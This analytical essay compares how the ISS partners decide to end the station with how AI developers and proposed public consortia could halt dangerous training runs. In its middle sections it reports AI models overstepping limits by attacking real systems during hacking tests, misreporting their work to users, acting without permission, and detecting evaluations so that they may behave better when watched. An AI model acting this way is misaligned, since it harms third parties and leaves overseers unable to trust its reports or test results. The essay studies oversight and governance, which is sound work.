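In July 2022, five months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the new head of Roscosmos, Yuri Borisov, told President Putin that Russia had decided to leave the station "after 2024". NASA said it had received no official notice. Without written notice, the one-year notice period under Article 28 never began, so the announcement had no legal effect. It was also vague, since "after 2024" could mean 2025 or 2035.

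Russia and the United States agreed that same year to keep carrying each other's crew members without charge. At least one person from each country has to be on board to operate the two halves of the station, so each side needed a way to get its people there even if its own spacecraft could not fly.

In April 2023 Russia confirmed that it would stay until 2028. Dmitry Bakanov, Borisov's successor, repeated that date after meeting NASA's acting head in mid-2025, and said the two agencies would work on bringing the station down by 2030, according to *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend International Space Station Operations* in The Moscow Times. In July 2026, four years after Russia announced its departure, he agreed to a second extension, through 2030.

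After the same invasion, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia and kept its collider running. The station's partners could not similarly detach the Russian segment and keep operating the station as before.

### Deciding when to bring it down

The station's partners have set its end date through separate national commitments, whereas ITER's treaty has an expiry date that the members can extend only by unanimous vote. The Biden administration announced in 2021 that the United States would continue until 2030, and Congress wrote the date into law the next year. Europe and Japan agreed in 2022, Canada in 2023 and Russia last. If one partner refuses an extension, the others can legally continue, though a refusal by Russia or the United States might end the project in practice.

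The partners may soon change the station's retirement date again. A bill in the US Senate would let NASA operate the station until 2032. In October 2026 Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, told the upper house of parliament that Russia was discussing the same date with its partners (Kommersant's *Работу МКС могут продлить до 2032 года* (2026)). Bakanov said the American side had asked for a later date and that the station might come down in 2031 or 2032, according to Moskva 24's *"Роскосмос" допустил затопление МКС в 2031–2032 годах* (2026). Turner's *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks* (2026) notes that the leak complicates these plans. The partners would rely for longer on a tunnel whose cracks they don't fully understand.

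The partners' board wants a decision by the end of 2026 on whether to keep the station running longer or bring it down, because governments need time to approve the plan and buy the necessary spacecraft. The board's NASA chair could presumably settle technical details of the descent if the partners were deadlocked. The choice of year looks more like a political question, and the memorandum provides only for consultation on such questions.

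Failing to decide what to do with the station would be dangerous. Unlike a collider, which would stay in its tunnel if everyone stopped work on it, an abandoned station would eventually fall out of orbit, and heavy pieces could hit populated areas. In 2024 NASA commissioned SpaceX to build a vehicle to guide the station down. The plan was to launch the vehicle in 2029 and end the station's life in 2031, which Scientific American called a very tight schedule. NASA's independent safety panel has warned for years that the station could fail before anyone can bring it down under control. In *After the ISS*, Kennedy (2026) expects the descent in the early 2030s, with any surviving debris landing in a remote part of the Pacific.

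The partners therefore need money, working equipment and some cooperation even to stop. If Russia had left in 2025, the others would have had to find another way to keep the station at a safe height until they could dispose of it.

### Why nobody has left

Russia also had much to lose by leaving. Its modules draw some of their electricity from American solar panels, and it had no other station for its cosmonauts. It plans to start launching a new station in 2028, and Manturov said that extending the current station's operation would not change this, according to Sputnik's *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题* (2026). If Russia had left soon after 2024, it could for years have sent crews into orbit only briefly or as another country's guests.

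This mutual dependence has probably done more than Article 28 to keep the partners together, but it may be weakening. American cargo ships have also begun to raise the station's orbit, and Russia will have less reason to stay once it has its own working station. The dependence also made the leak harder to deal with. NASA couldn't simply insist on closing the tunnel permanently, because the port behind it receives Russian cargo ships, and the agencies were still studying whether those ships could dock elsewhere.

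Ferrazzani and Farand (2014), both of ESA, recommended the station's legal experience as a model for future international projects. But its exit clause, which requires a year's notice, applies to partners whose modules are bolted together. A year's notice might do very little to hold the members of a project if each could take home a working copy of what they had built.

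## What halting an AI training run involves, and how companies decide now

An engineer can stop an AI training run in minutes by typing a command, whereas bringing down the space station will take years of planning and a purpose-built spacecraft. Deciding when to stop a run is harder, and so is controlling what it has already produced.

### Checkpoints and idle chips

Developers train a frontier model in stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Later stages usually include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts the model's weights according to how well it did. Many of these tasks involve running programs or operating a computer. A dangerous ability could emerge at any stage, but a model is most likely to cause harm during the later stages of training, when it could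 affect the real world if the barrier around its practice environment failed.

The training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights and the other data needed to resume training. Developers rely on checkpoints because hardware often fails. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, more than eight a day. After an interruption, the run restarts from the last checkpoint and loses only the work done since then. Developers can also stop a run deliberately and resume it later from a checkpoint.

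The checkpoint remains after the halt. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough computers could continue the training elsewhere. If the run was halted near its end, they might not need to, because the checkpoint may be almost as capable as the finished model would have been.

Idle computers also cost money. If a run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a day's halt costs $4.8 million and a 30-day halt costs $144 million. The developer can recover some of this by giving the chips other work, such as answering customers' questions, but staff could also use them to start a new run that the halt doesn't cover. The delay probably hurts a company more than the expense, since its competitors keep training.

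### Four different halts

News reports about a company "stopping" a model can refer to very different decisions.

| Decision | What it stops | What the developer still has |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the training run | Further training | Checkpoints from which it can resume |
| Withhold the model from release | Use by customers and the public | A working model that staff can use, including to build the next one |
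| Bar internal use | Use by staff and by the company's automated systems | Weights that someone could steal or put back into use |
| Delete the weights | All use, if no copy survives | The data, code and knowledge to train a similar model |

Withholding a model from release makes it harder for outsiders to misuse, but does little to stop the model from sabotaging its own developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, treats sabotage as mainly an internal danger for now. Anthropic explains that AI systems working inside a major AI company could manipulate how the company trains their successors and the evidence it uses to judge their safety.

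Deleting the weights comes closest to abandonment. But it is hard to prove that no copy remains, and deletion destroys evidence that investigators may need.

### Tests that the model recognises

A company might halt a run because a model passes a test of dangerous skills, behaves badly in a simulated job, or does something harmful in real use. Developers also use other AI models to monitor a model's actions and the reasoning text it produces while planning them. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded in *Loss of Oversight* that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

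One problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

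A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and a test catches a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and never flags a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2 per cent:

P(dangerous | pass) = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.022

Now suppose that a dangerous model suspects a test 96 per cent of the time and behaves well whenever it does. The test then catches it only 3.2 per cent of the time (0.04 × 0.8), and passing says almost nothing:

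P(dangerous | pass) = (0.1 × 0.968) / (0.1 × 0.968 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.097

This is a worst case, because a model may suspect a test and behave no differently. Anthropic looked for signs that suspicion affected behaviour, with tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

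A failed test is still informative, though a developer may be tempted to explain it away. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left the model's internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In its reasoning, the model often claimed that the targets were part of the simulation.

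Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model's justifications for this claim were invalid. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

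Evidence can also arrive too late. After learning that Claude models might have reached the internet during hacking tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts, and that Anthropic noticed the gap only in August. The missed transcripts contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By August Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

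Even with good evidence, a developer needs a threshold to judge it against, and people disagree about where to set one. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

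In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disagreed, citing an estimate by METR, an independent evaluation group, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times and possibly up to 3 times. That speed-up differs from a doubling as Anthropic's policy measures it. Since July, the policy has specified that steady overall progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Mowshowitz thinks these judgements ultimately depend on "vibes", though he adds that they usually lead to good decisions.

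### What developers stopped in 2026

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model could complete harder tasks without help than its predecessors could, but was less honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

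Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). But OpenAI decided to withhold a model, not to stop training. It said it would concentrate on making future models safer, and it expected them to be even more capable. In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

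The tests worked in that OpenAI acted on the results and gave up a nearly finished product. That decision was also easier for OpenAI than it might be for a public consortium with only one planned model, because OpenAI could move on to its next version within weeks.

Anthropic made a narrower decision in October. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. It described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This removed one way the evaluations could cause harm and let the rest of the testing continue, much as American health officials once redirected flu grants to safer experiments.

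The AI Security Institute had also paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the Mythos 5 incident. It set three conditions for resuming: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had met these conditions and could resume most of its testing by 1 October, about two months after it disclosed the incident. The institute both set the conditions and judged whether it had met them, but because it published them in advance, outsiders could compare its account with what it had promised.

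### Promises to stop, and who keeps them

Anthropic once had the best-known promise to halt training. Its original 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company removed this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It did not lower any safeguards already in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

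Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Many outsiders considered this a broken promise, as Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Anthropic may be right about what is safest in a race, but it already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. It dropped the promise when keeping it looked likely to become a burden, which is when others would have needed to rely on it.

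The version of July 2026 contains two conditional promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
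- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, existing or imminent, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose instead that Anthropic is a few months ahead of a rival with poor safeguards. That may not be a significant lead, and not every competitor is careful, so Anthropic might not be bound by either promise. Racing is most tempting in this situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so. The second promise is also hard to trigger, because a single secretive competitor could keep Anthropic from getting the evidence it needs.

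At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission. If the case for continuing depends heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Either can therefore refuse when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest.

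This works less well as a hold point for training. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, not before each stage of a run. The policy does not specify whether a run must stop while the board and trust deliberate. Outside reviewers have 30 days to comment on some reports, so their comments may arrive after the decision. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

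The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is more direct. If a model reaches a "critical" level of dangerous capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model at the lower "high" level needs safeguards before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. But OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and judges that overall risk will not meaningfully increase. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

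Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, envisaged pausing deployment or development if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. The third version, published in September 2025, focuses on approving finished models for use. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before a release and, for some dangers, before large-scale internal use. This is closer to stopping by default than Anthropic's rules are, but training a model does not require this approval.

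At all three companies, the people who make the final decision are appointed by the company or get their authority from its own rules. CERN also judged the safety of its own collider, but the governments represented on its Council could overrule its management.

### Pressure from a spy agency, a court and employees

In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency, which gathers intelligence and protects government communications, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on breaking encryption. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, the agency wanted only a small team to continue the work, in coordination with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

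In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The dispute resembles the one over bird flu papers in 2011, when the danger also lay partly in knowledge that already existed. Stopping the research would not undo the companies' existing discoveries, but it might prevent further ones. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing down, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

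A court could order a halt rather than request one. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

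The plaintiffs have two advantages over the people who tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider. They are suing the developers directly, and some of those developers' leaders agree that the technology could be catastrophic. But California's unfair competition law generally requires private plaintiffs to show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm is still in the future. Even if the plaintiffs win, several training runs could finish before the case is decided.

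On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

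Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong.

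A pause on general release does not by itself stop training or internal use, so it falls short of what the most worried employees wanted. In October, Anthropic said that policies against releasing dangerous models might also need to address the pace of research, and it plans to produce a framework for this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

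## Public AI consortia, planned and proposed, and what they say about stopping

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote their own rules on when to stop, whereas a public laboratory would answer to the governments that fund it. The public laboratory closest to opening is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). According to the Élysée, its founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission.

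### Private money and public computers

EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that private partners have promised an initial €800 million over five years and that the public side will provide computing time. If the €800 million is part of the €1 billion or more that Telecompaper reported, companies and investors may be supplying most of the money.

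EFAI's private partners could outvote the governments if votes depend on contributions and the public computing time doesn't count as one. It is unclear what legal form EFAI will take, what rights its private partners will have, or who could halt a training run and by how many votes. EFAI has an advisory committee whose members include Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). But advisers can usually only recommend a halt.

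The private money is about €160 million a year. At $2 an hour per chip, that would be enough to rent 100,000 chips for only about five weeks, so EFAI will depend heavily on public computers for any large run. Whoever controls those computers could stop a run by withdrawing them, even if EFAI's board were deadlocked.

EFAI probably grew out of the European Frontier AI initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission were promoting a year earlier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, reported that the initiative was due to launch in late March. If the two are the same project, it launched about eight months late. The initiative's early research priorities included reinforcement learning and AI agents, according to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. Such training can be dangerous in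 itself, so EFAI may need a way to stop a run well before it has anything to release.

European law might not fill this gap. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the market, but this power is better suited to a finished product than to a training run. The Commission also helped found EFAI, so it would be regulating a project it had promoted. France's nuclear regulator is in a stronger position with ITER because it does not sit on the ITER Council.

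### How Europe votes on shared computers

The EU already shares computing through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which buys supercomputers and makes them available to researchers and companies in the participating countries. Its Governing Board tries to reach consensus and votes if it cannot.

The EU, represented by the Commission, holds half the votes on the board, and the participating states share the other half. General administrative decisions need 75 per cent of all votes, including those of absent members. The states have equal votes on these matters, but their votes on buying and running a supercomputer depend on how much each state has contributed.

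On general matters, a decision therefore needs the support of the Commission and at least half of the states. The Commission can block a decision alone, but the states can do so only if more than half of them withhold support.

If EFAI adopted the rule for general matters, each of its seven governments would have about 7 per cent of the votes. If a run continued by default, a stop order would need the votes of the Commission and at least four governments, so even six governments could not stop the run without the Commission. If the run needed approval to continue, the Commission or any four governments could stop it by voting no.

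EuroHPC's rules were reasonable for buying and sharing expensive machines, where a few weeks' disagreement does little harm. An emergency halt would have to come from someone closer to the computers. The operator of a supercomputer could presumably suspend a user's access without waiting for the board, but it would need to know that the run was dangerous. A contract protecting it from claims for lost computing time would also help.

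Europe also plans much larger shared facilities. The EU opened a call for seven "gigafactories" in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). A paper from the Council of the EU estimates that each will cost €3–5 billion, so all seven would cost €21–35 billion, many times EFAI's initial funding. The paper favours a "more industrial and market-driven" approach, in which interested companies could form partnerships with the EU and EuroHPC countries.

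A public partner in a gigafactory could require its consent for the largest training runs. This requirement would cover private developers using the site as well as a public laboratory. But a company that disliked it could train its model elsewhere, and the private partners would lose that company's business.

### Does another laboratory add to the race?

A successful European laboratory could speed up the race by giving existing developers one more competitor to worry about.

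The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that proposed a "CERN for AI", takes the opposite view. Its *Frontier AI Initiative* argues that the earlier Franco-German plan would shield researchers from commercial and geopolitical pressure to "release or perish". A non-profit laboratory could try new approaches that companies have less reason to explore, and put research ahead of short-term gains in capability.

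This answers the commercial part of the objection well. If a laboratory has no customers to lose, a month's halt costs it mainly computing time and salaries. The geopolitical part is harder to answer, because governments would fund the laboratory in large part to catch up with the United States and China. LOHAFEX had no product to sell either, and Germany still came under diplomatic pressure to let it continue.

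At its present size, EFAI might not speed up the race much. In its first three years, the laboratory CFG proposes would cost about thirty times EFAI's initial funding. Rivals are unlikely to change their plans because of a much smaller laboratory that has yet to open, though a breakthrough in method could change that.

This protection from commercial pressure may also be temporary. The earlier plan was to hand successful projects over to companies once "private capital can take over", and CFG considers this justified. After a handover, the public members could no longer stop the work by vote unless the contract preserved that right. The new owners would also have investors and competitors, so commercial pressure could return just as the model became valuable. To keep its power to stop the work, a consortium would have to attach conditions to the weights before handing them over.

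### A CERN for AI with expert boards

The Centre for Future Generations' proposed laboratory would have more formal oversight. A Member Representative Board would protect its mission, and two independent expert boards would check its work. The Mission Alignment board would consider whether the work served the laboratory's goals. The Scaling & Deployment board would be the natural place to discuss whether to train a larger model or release a finished one.

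CFG says the expert boards would provide "crucial guidance" but leaves ultimate control with the member countries. The experts could therefore end up like the American biosecurity board during the bird flu dispute, able to say that something was dangerous but not to prevent it. Governments may prefer this because ministers, unlike a panel of scientists, answer to voters for their decisions. The arrangement would be safer if the expert boards could at least impose a short halt while the members met.

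Membership would begin with countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. If all joined, the members' board would represent 33 governments. A group that size might take weeks to agree on a halt, while a training run could finish in a few months.

CFG suggests tiers of membership so that more countries can join later without gaining access to sensitive technology. The tiers would also affect decisions about whether to stop dangerous work. A country that could vote but not see the test results would have to trust the members that had seen them. If only the inner tier could vote, the other members would share the risk without having a say in the decision.

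In a legal comparison commissioned by the think tank, the non-profit The Good Lobby considered setting up the laboratory as a joint undertaking, the same legal form as EuroHPC. Despite the proposal's name, the laboratory's voting rules might then be quite different from those of CERN, where each member state has one vote and the Commission has none.

### Intelsat and the power of the largest shareholder

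William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, proposes a different model for a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. His "Intelsat for AGI" would weight each member's vote by its ownership share and have special rules for larger training runs.

Intelsat was an international organisation that built and owned a global network of communications satellites. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and MacAskill argue that it is a useful precedent because AGI, like satellite communication, will probably have mainly commercial uses, whereas CERN was built for science. They also argue that Intelsat left both the United States and its allies better off than if the United States had acted alone.

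The obvious objection is that the largest owner may control the project. For example, when Intelsat began in 1964, its American participant, a private company called Comsat, had 61 per cent of the votes. Western European members together had 30.5 per cent, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 per cent.

An important decision needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held, which at first meant 73.5 votes. If the members had not settled certain budgets and contracts after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5, so 69.5 votes were enough.

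| Members in favour | Votes | At first (73.5 needed) | After 60 days, for certain budgets and contracts (69.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except Comsat | 39 | Fails | Fails |
| Comsat alone | 61 | Fails | Fails |
| Comsat, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
| Comsat and all the Europeans | 91.5 | Passes | Passes |

Comsat could block any decision but needed support from other members to pass one. The Europeans could delay a contract if they voted together, but only for 60 days if the three other members sided with Comsat.

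That deadlock rule made sense for getting satellites into orbit on time, but under it, refusing to approve a dangerous training run would only delay the run. If the members most worried about a run had 30.5 per cent of the votes, they could block its approval for two months, after which the others could go ahead without answering their concerns. If a run continued unless members voted to stop it, members in the position of Comsat's partners could not stop it even if they all voted together.

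Intelsat's permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, gave the smaller members more influence. It capped any one governor's share of the board's votes at 40 per cent. If the governors could not agree unanimously, a substantive decision needed the approval of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their share.

On a board of 20, this meant that 17 governors could overrule Comsat, which needed three allies to block them. Under the same rule, an AI consortium's largest funder would need three dependable allies to protect a run that nearly everyone else considered dangerous.

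Hadshar and MacAskill's argument about mutual benefit is a partial reply to the objection. Allies may sensibly accept a dominant partner if the alternative is a project they have no say in. The United States may also refuse to join without a large vote. But an ally could share in the profits without being able to stop the work.

The special rules for larger runs may matter more than the ordinary voting weights. If they required broader support before such a run began, they would act as a hold point and give smaller members their best chance to refuse it.

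Intelsat also became a private company in 2001. Its satellites kept working, but member governments no longer ran the business through their votes. An AI consortium that expects to earn money might one day be privatized too, and much more would be at stake than telephone and television service.

### When outsiders keep training

Even a consortium with excellent rules can stop only its own training runs. If it halts for six months because its next model might be dangerous, a rival three months behind could reach the same level halfway through the halt.

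How much this matters depends on the danger. If the consortium's model has learned to deceive its testers, or might break out of its training environment, stopping the run prevents the harm that model could do, and the rival's model may not have the same fault. If the danger is that anyone could use such a capable model to design a weapon, the halt delays it by only three months, although governments could use that time to prepare.

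In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) propose a consortium that would have no rivals because it would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would enforce a moratorium on such work everywhere else, while companies could still build AI for narrower purposes. The consortium would focus on safety, keep its work highly secure, share the benefits among its members and abort dangerous runs.

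In this design, halting one project would halt the most advanced research worldwide. If the moratorium holds, that answers the objection about outsiders. But a mistaken stop would do more harm, because no other laboratory could continue the useful work. A missed danger would also be worse if members trusted the only laboratory too much. Outside experts would need enough access to challenge the laboratory's conclusions, but not enough to copy its models.

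The proposal depends on the moratorium, but Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what rules would enforce it. They present MAGIC as a description of where governance should end up. That is a fair aim for a short proposal, but it does not solve the hardest problem, which is getting countries with leading AI companies to close down some of their most valuable research and then trust an institution they only partly control.

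Other proposals start with fewer countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that countries other than the United States and China should develop advanced AI together. Such a group might be easier to assemble than a worldwide monopoly, since its members all have reason to avoid depending on the two leaders. But the objection about outsiders applies fully to this group, because most of the leading developers would remain outside it.

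A smaller consortium could still increase the effect of its halts by publishing the evidence that led it to stop, so that other developers could look for the same fault. It could also agree in advance with another laboratory that both would pause if either found a specified danger. Having its own advanced models might help it be heard in negotiations, but would also make it another competitor until the others agreed.

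### Who could give the order

Of these designs, MAGIC has the clearest plan for stopping a dangerous run. The consortium would abort the run, and the moratorium is meant to keep anyone else from continuing it. The consortium's members would still have to decide which person or committee could give the order at short notice.

In CFG's CERN for AI, the member countries would make the final decision, with two expert boards to warn them. This makes clear who is responsible, but the members could act in time only if their board could meet quickly or had authorized someone else to halt a run before it met. In an Intelsat for AGI, the owners would decide by weighted vote, so the power to stop a run would depend heavily on the size of the largest share and on the special rules for larger runs.

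EFAI is the only one of these laboratories with a starting date, and it is still unclear who could stop a training run there. If it opens in the second quarter of 2027 as planned, its founders have four to seven months to decide who can before work begins.

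## How many votes it should take to stop a training run

The table lists the main halts in the earlier cases.

| Case | Who stopped the work | Rule | Default outcome | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists | Voluntary | Continue | 13 months after colleagues asked for a committee | Resumed in 1975 with containment |
| Cambridge, 1976 | City council | Majority vote, 5–4 | Continue | Two weeks after the NIH guidelines appeared | Resumed in 1977 under stricter rules |
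| Bird flu, 2012 | Flu researchers | Voluntary | Continue | After the disputed experiments had ended | Resumed after a year |
| US virus research, 2014 | White House and funding agencies | Funder's decision | Continue | Four months after an anthrax accident | Funding resumed after three years, with extra review |
| US gain-of-function research, 2025 | President and NIH | Presidential order | Continue | Six weeks from order to suspension | Suspended projects still waiting |
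| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Scientists and some funders | Voluntary | Continue | 32 years after a published warning | No known attempt to make them |
| LOHAFEX, 2009 | German research ministry | One ministry's decision | Continue | Six days after the ship sailed | Released after 13 days |
| LEP collider, 2000 | CERN's directors | Directors' decision, which a divided Council left in place | Close | Two weeks | Closed for good |
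| ITER assembly, 2022 | French nuclear regulator | Consent needed at a hold point | Stop | Almost a year after ITER applied | Joining the modules still needs consent |
| Space station repair, 2026 | Roscosmos, after NASA had sheltered its crew | Each agency controls its own staff and modules | Continue | About two hours | Leak still unresolved in July |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI | Company decision | No release without approval | Shortly before the planned release | Successor released in November |

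In most cases, whoever stopped the work already controlled the people, the money or the site. No multinational council in the table voted to halt work because it was dangerous. CERN's Council came closest when it failed to overrule a closure, but that closure had nothing to do with danger. The only counted majority vote was in Cambridge, where the councillors neither funded nor ran the research.

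The cases differ most in speed. People in direct control acted within hours or days, while those who first had to persuade their colleagues took months or years. This is a good reason for a consortium to put someone near the computers in charge of emergencies, but there is almost no historical evidence on how many governments should have to agree to a longer halt. A simple model can help estimate that number.

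### Seven governments and one run

Suppose *n* governments vote on whether to stop a training run. Each recognises a dangerous run with probability *p* and wrongly condemns a safe one with probability *q*, and they judge independently. The run stops if at least *k* of them vote to stop it. The chances of a stop are then:

P(stop | dangerous) = Σ C(n,i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, adding the terms from i = k to i = n

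P(stop | safe) = Σ C(n,i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, adding the same terms

C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose *i* governments out of *n*. For example, there are 21 ways to choose two out of seven.

EFAI has seven founding governments, so let *n* be 7. Suppose each government votes to stop 70 per cent of dangerous runs and 10 per cent of safe ones. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured how well governments judge training runs.

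| Votes needed to stop | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.98% | 52% | 0.497 |
| 2 | 99.6% | 15% | 0.161 |
| 3 | 97% | 2.6% | 0.168 |
| 4 | 87% | 0.3% | 0.633 |
| 5 | 65% | 0.02% | 1.765 |
| 6 | 33% | Almost none | 3.353 |
| 7 | 8% | Almost none | 4.588 |

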